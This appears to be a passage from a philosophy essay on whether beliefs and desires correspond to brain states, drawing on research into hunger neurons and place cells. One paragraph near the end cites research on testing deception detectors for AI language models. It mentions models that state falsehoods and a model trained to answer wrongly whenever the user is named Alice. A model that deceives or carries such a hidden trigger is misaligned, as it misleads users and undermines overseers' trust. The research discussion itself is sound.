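But the neurons do more than make animals want food. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) describes their effects on anxiety, risk-taking and exploration. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of these neurons early in life were worse at finding food but learned normally in a water maze and a fear test. In adult mice, destroying the neurons reduced eating in some experiments but not in others, according to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy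 deficit in mice* (2025).

Hunger neurons almost stop firing within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. If their firing were the desire for food, the desire would vanish just as the mouse started to eat. Chen and colleagues propose that the firing leaves a lasting change elsewhere in the brain. In support of this, mice still ate heavily when food arrived half an hour after the light used to activate these neurons had gone off. So the desire, if the mouse has one, is probably spread over several brain areas and outlasts the activity that started it.

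### Whose map is it?

Rosenberg relies on place cells when he argues that only the experimenter has a map. Robinson and colleagues changed the behaviour of mice by switching on chosen place cells, and what the mice did depended on where those cells normally fired. It is now hard to believe that the map plays no part in what the animal does. But Rosenberg never denied that the firing causes behaviour. In his piece for Duke Science & Society, he writes that some firings record location and others record smells only because of their place in the chain of causes that leads to behaviour.

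Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, think a state's place in such a chain can be enough to give it content. On their account, a state in a sensory system represents something if three things are true:

- It carries information about that thing, which means that the thing is more likely to be present when the state occurs.
- It belongs to a range of similar states that match a range of similar things in the world.
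- The animal uses it to guide behaviour towards that thing.

Like Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, they add that producing such states must be a function of the system, which leaves room for error.

Thomson and Piccinini's examples include an area of the monkey's visual cortex where each neuron responds most to movement in one direction. In experiments from the early 1990s, researchers stimulated a small cluster of these neurons while monkeys judged which way something was moving, and the monkeys' answers shifted towards the direction the cluster preferred. Disabling the area with chemicals impaired judgements of movement but not other visual judgements. Thomson and Piccinini conclude that neuroscientists no longer have to assume that representations exist, since they routinely observe and manipulate them. The two leave out the representation of space, but place cells appear to pass the same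 tests.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, objects that nobody can observe that a neuron represents something. A sceptic can accept that stimulating neurons shifts a monkey's answers and still say that the researchers changed only a neural cause. To call that cause a representation, we need a theory of what gives a state its content, which the experiments can't supply. Drayson still thinks the experiments support the existence of representations, though indirectly, as part of what may be the best theory of how animals behave.

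This seems right, and it explains why Rosenberg can accept all these results. He agrees with Thomson and Piccinini about what the cells do, but they disagree about whether that is enough for content. If a map in the brain needed a reader, as Rosenberg's complaint suggests, the reader would need its own map, and his regress would return. Thomson and Piccinini avoid the regress because on their account a map only has to guide behaviour, not be read. Rosenberg can still reject their account, but then he has to say what else content requires and why beliefs must have it.

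Even on Thomson and Piccinini's account, a mouse's sense of place is very different from Mary's belief that the shop has bread. Mary can believe this because someone told her, and she can doubt it, deny it or conclude from it that the baker is back from holiday. She can also believe that the corner shop has bread but that the oldest shop in town does not, without realising that they are the same shop. Thomson and Piccinini say that they are not trying to explain thoughts of this kind, or thoughts about numbers and unicorns.

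One experiment with monkeys is a small step towards finding belief-like states in the brain. A monkey sees a spot flash briefly on a screen, waits for up to 40 seconds, and then gets a reward for looking at where the spot was. While it waits, many neurons in the front of its brain keep firing in a way that depends on where the spot appeared. These neurons carry information about something the monkey can no longer see. Mary's belief about the shop must do the same if she is to have it while she is at home.

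Rosenberg relies on the likeness between rat and human brains, but it can also be used against him. Researchers have recorded neurons in the human hippocampus that respond to particular places, and if such neurons have content in a mouse, they very likely have it in Mary. That would refute his claim to Marshall that nothing like content exists at any level of the brain. Mary's belief about bread might still need much more than a place cell can provide.

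### When categories and mechanisms don't line up

People who look for beliefs and desires in the brain usually start with everyday words such as "fear", "hunger" and "memory", but there may be no single mechanism for what each word names. In 2022 Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver described how hard it is to find out whether there is one.

Suppose researchers want to know whether freezing in box A and avoiding a chamber both depend on a memory that a place is dangerous. They can check whether the two tasks use the same mechanism. But no two mechanisms are exactly alike, so they have to decide which differences matter and which parts of the brain belong to the mechanism rather than to its background. Both decisions depend on what the mechanism is for, and so on which tasks call on the memory, which is what the researchers were trying to find out. Francken, Slors and Craver think progress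 is still possible. They expect scientists to go round this circle repeatedly, revising their categories and their picture of the brain together.

The experiments on mice already show several kinds of mismatch, one of which is that a single word can cover several mechanisms. Bacharach and colleagues switched on hunger and then suppressed dopamine neurons whenever a mouse approached food. The mice approached as often as before but ate much less, so approaching food and eating it are partly separable. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) reports something similar for fear. It describes groups of neurons that were all active during the event the mice remembered. Reactivating neurons that had been active during a shock or while the mice froze made them freeze again, but reactivating neurons that had been active just before the shock did not.

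Hunger and thirst differ too, though we speak of wanting food and wanting water in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that an hour of activity in thirst neurons did not change how much mice drank afterwards. Thirst neurons affected drinking only if they were active while the mice could drink, whereas hunger neurons could affect eating without being active while the mice ate.

In other cases, one group of neurons combines what we would separate into belief and desire. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in rats that were heading for a goal in a maze. The cells' firing depended on the rat's direction as well as its place, and together the cells pointed towards the goal. When the researchers moved the goal, the pattern shifted towards the new location. The cells seem to represent both where the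 rat is and where it wants to go.

A belief should stay the same when only the goal changes, and *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) found more of this stability. Nine rats ran between water wells on a track while the researchers changed which wells gave water. The hippocampus represented places in much the same way on journeys to different goals. The two results are compatible if place cells keep a fairly stable map and add information about the current goal.

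Better access to the brain wouldn't remove these difficulties, as research on language models shows. Engineers can read and alter all of a model's internal states, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard to say what a model believes, and that there may sometimes be no definite answer. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. However, a prompt can apparently change what the model believes as well as what it says, so a model that contradicts an earlier answer may be honest both times. Another model may have learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, which looks more like a reflex than an attempt to mislead her. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances and checking whether the model behaves as it would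 if it held the supposed belief, much as one would with Mary.

Everyday categories may turn out to match the brain only partly in people as well. Jerry Fodor's version of the inner-cause view would be hard to defend if no separate state corresponded to each belief. Peter Carruthers's version would be easier to defend, because he already expects science to divide up beliefs and desires differently from everyday talk. On the pattern view, a poor match wouldn't make attributions false. But if the match were good, defenders of the pattern view would have to explain why the pattern in Mary's behaviour follows the divisions in her brain so closely.

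Defenders of the shortcut view could point out that a false theory may also match the facts in part. The epicycles that Ptolemy gave to Mars and Jupiter correspond to the Earth's own motion around the sun, but that motion doesn't carry the planets around the sky, as epicycles were supposed to do. Hunger neurons match the everyday idea of hunger more closely, because they do roughly what people suppose hunger does. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse work for food by whatever means it has learned.
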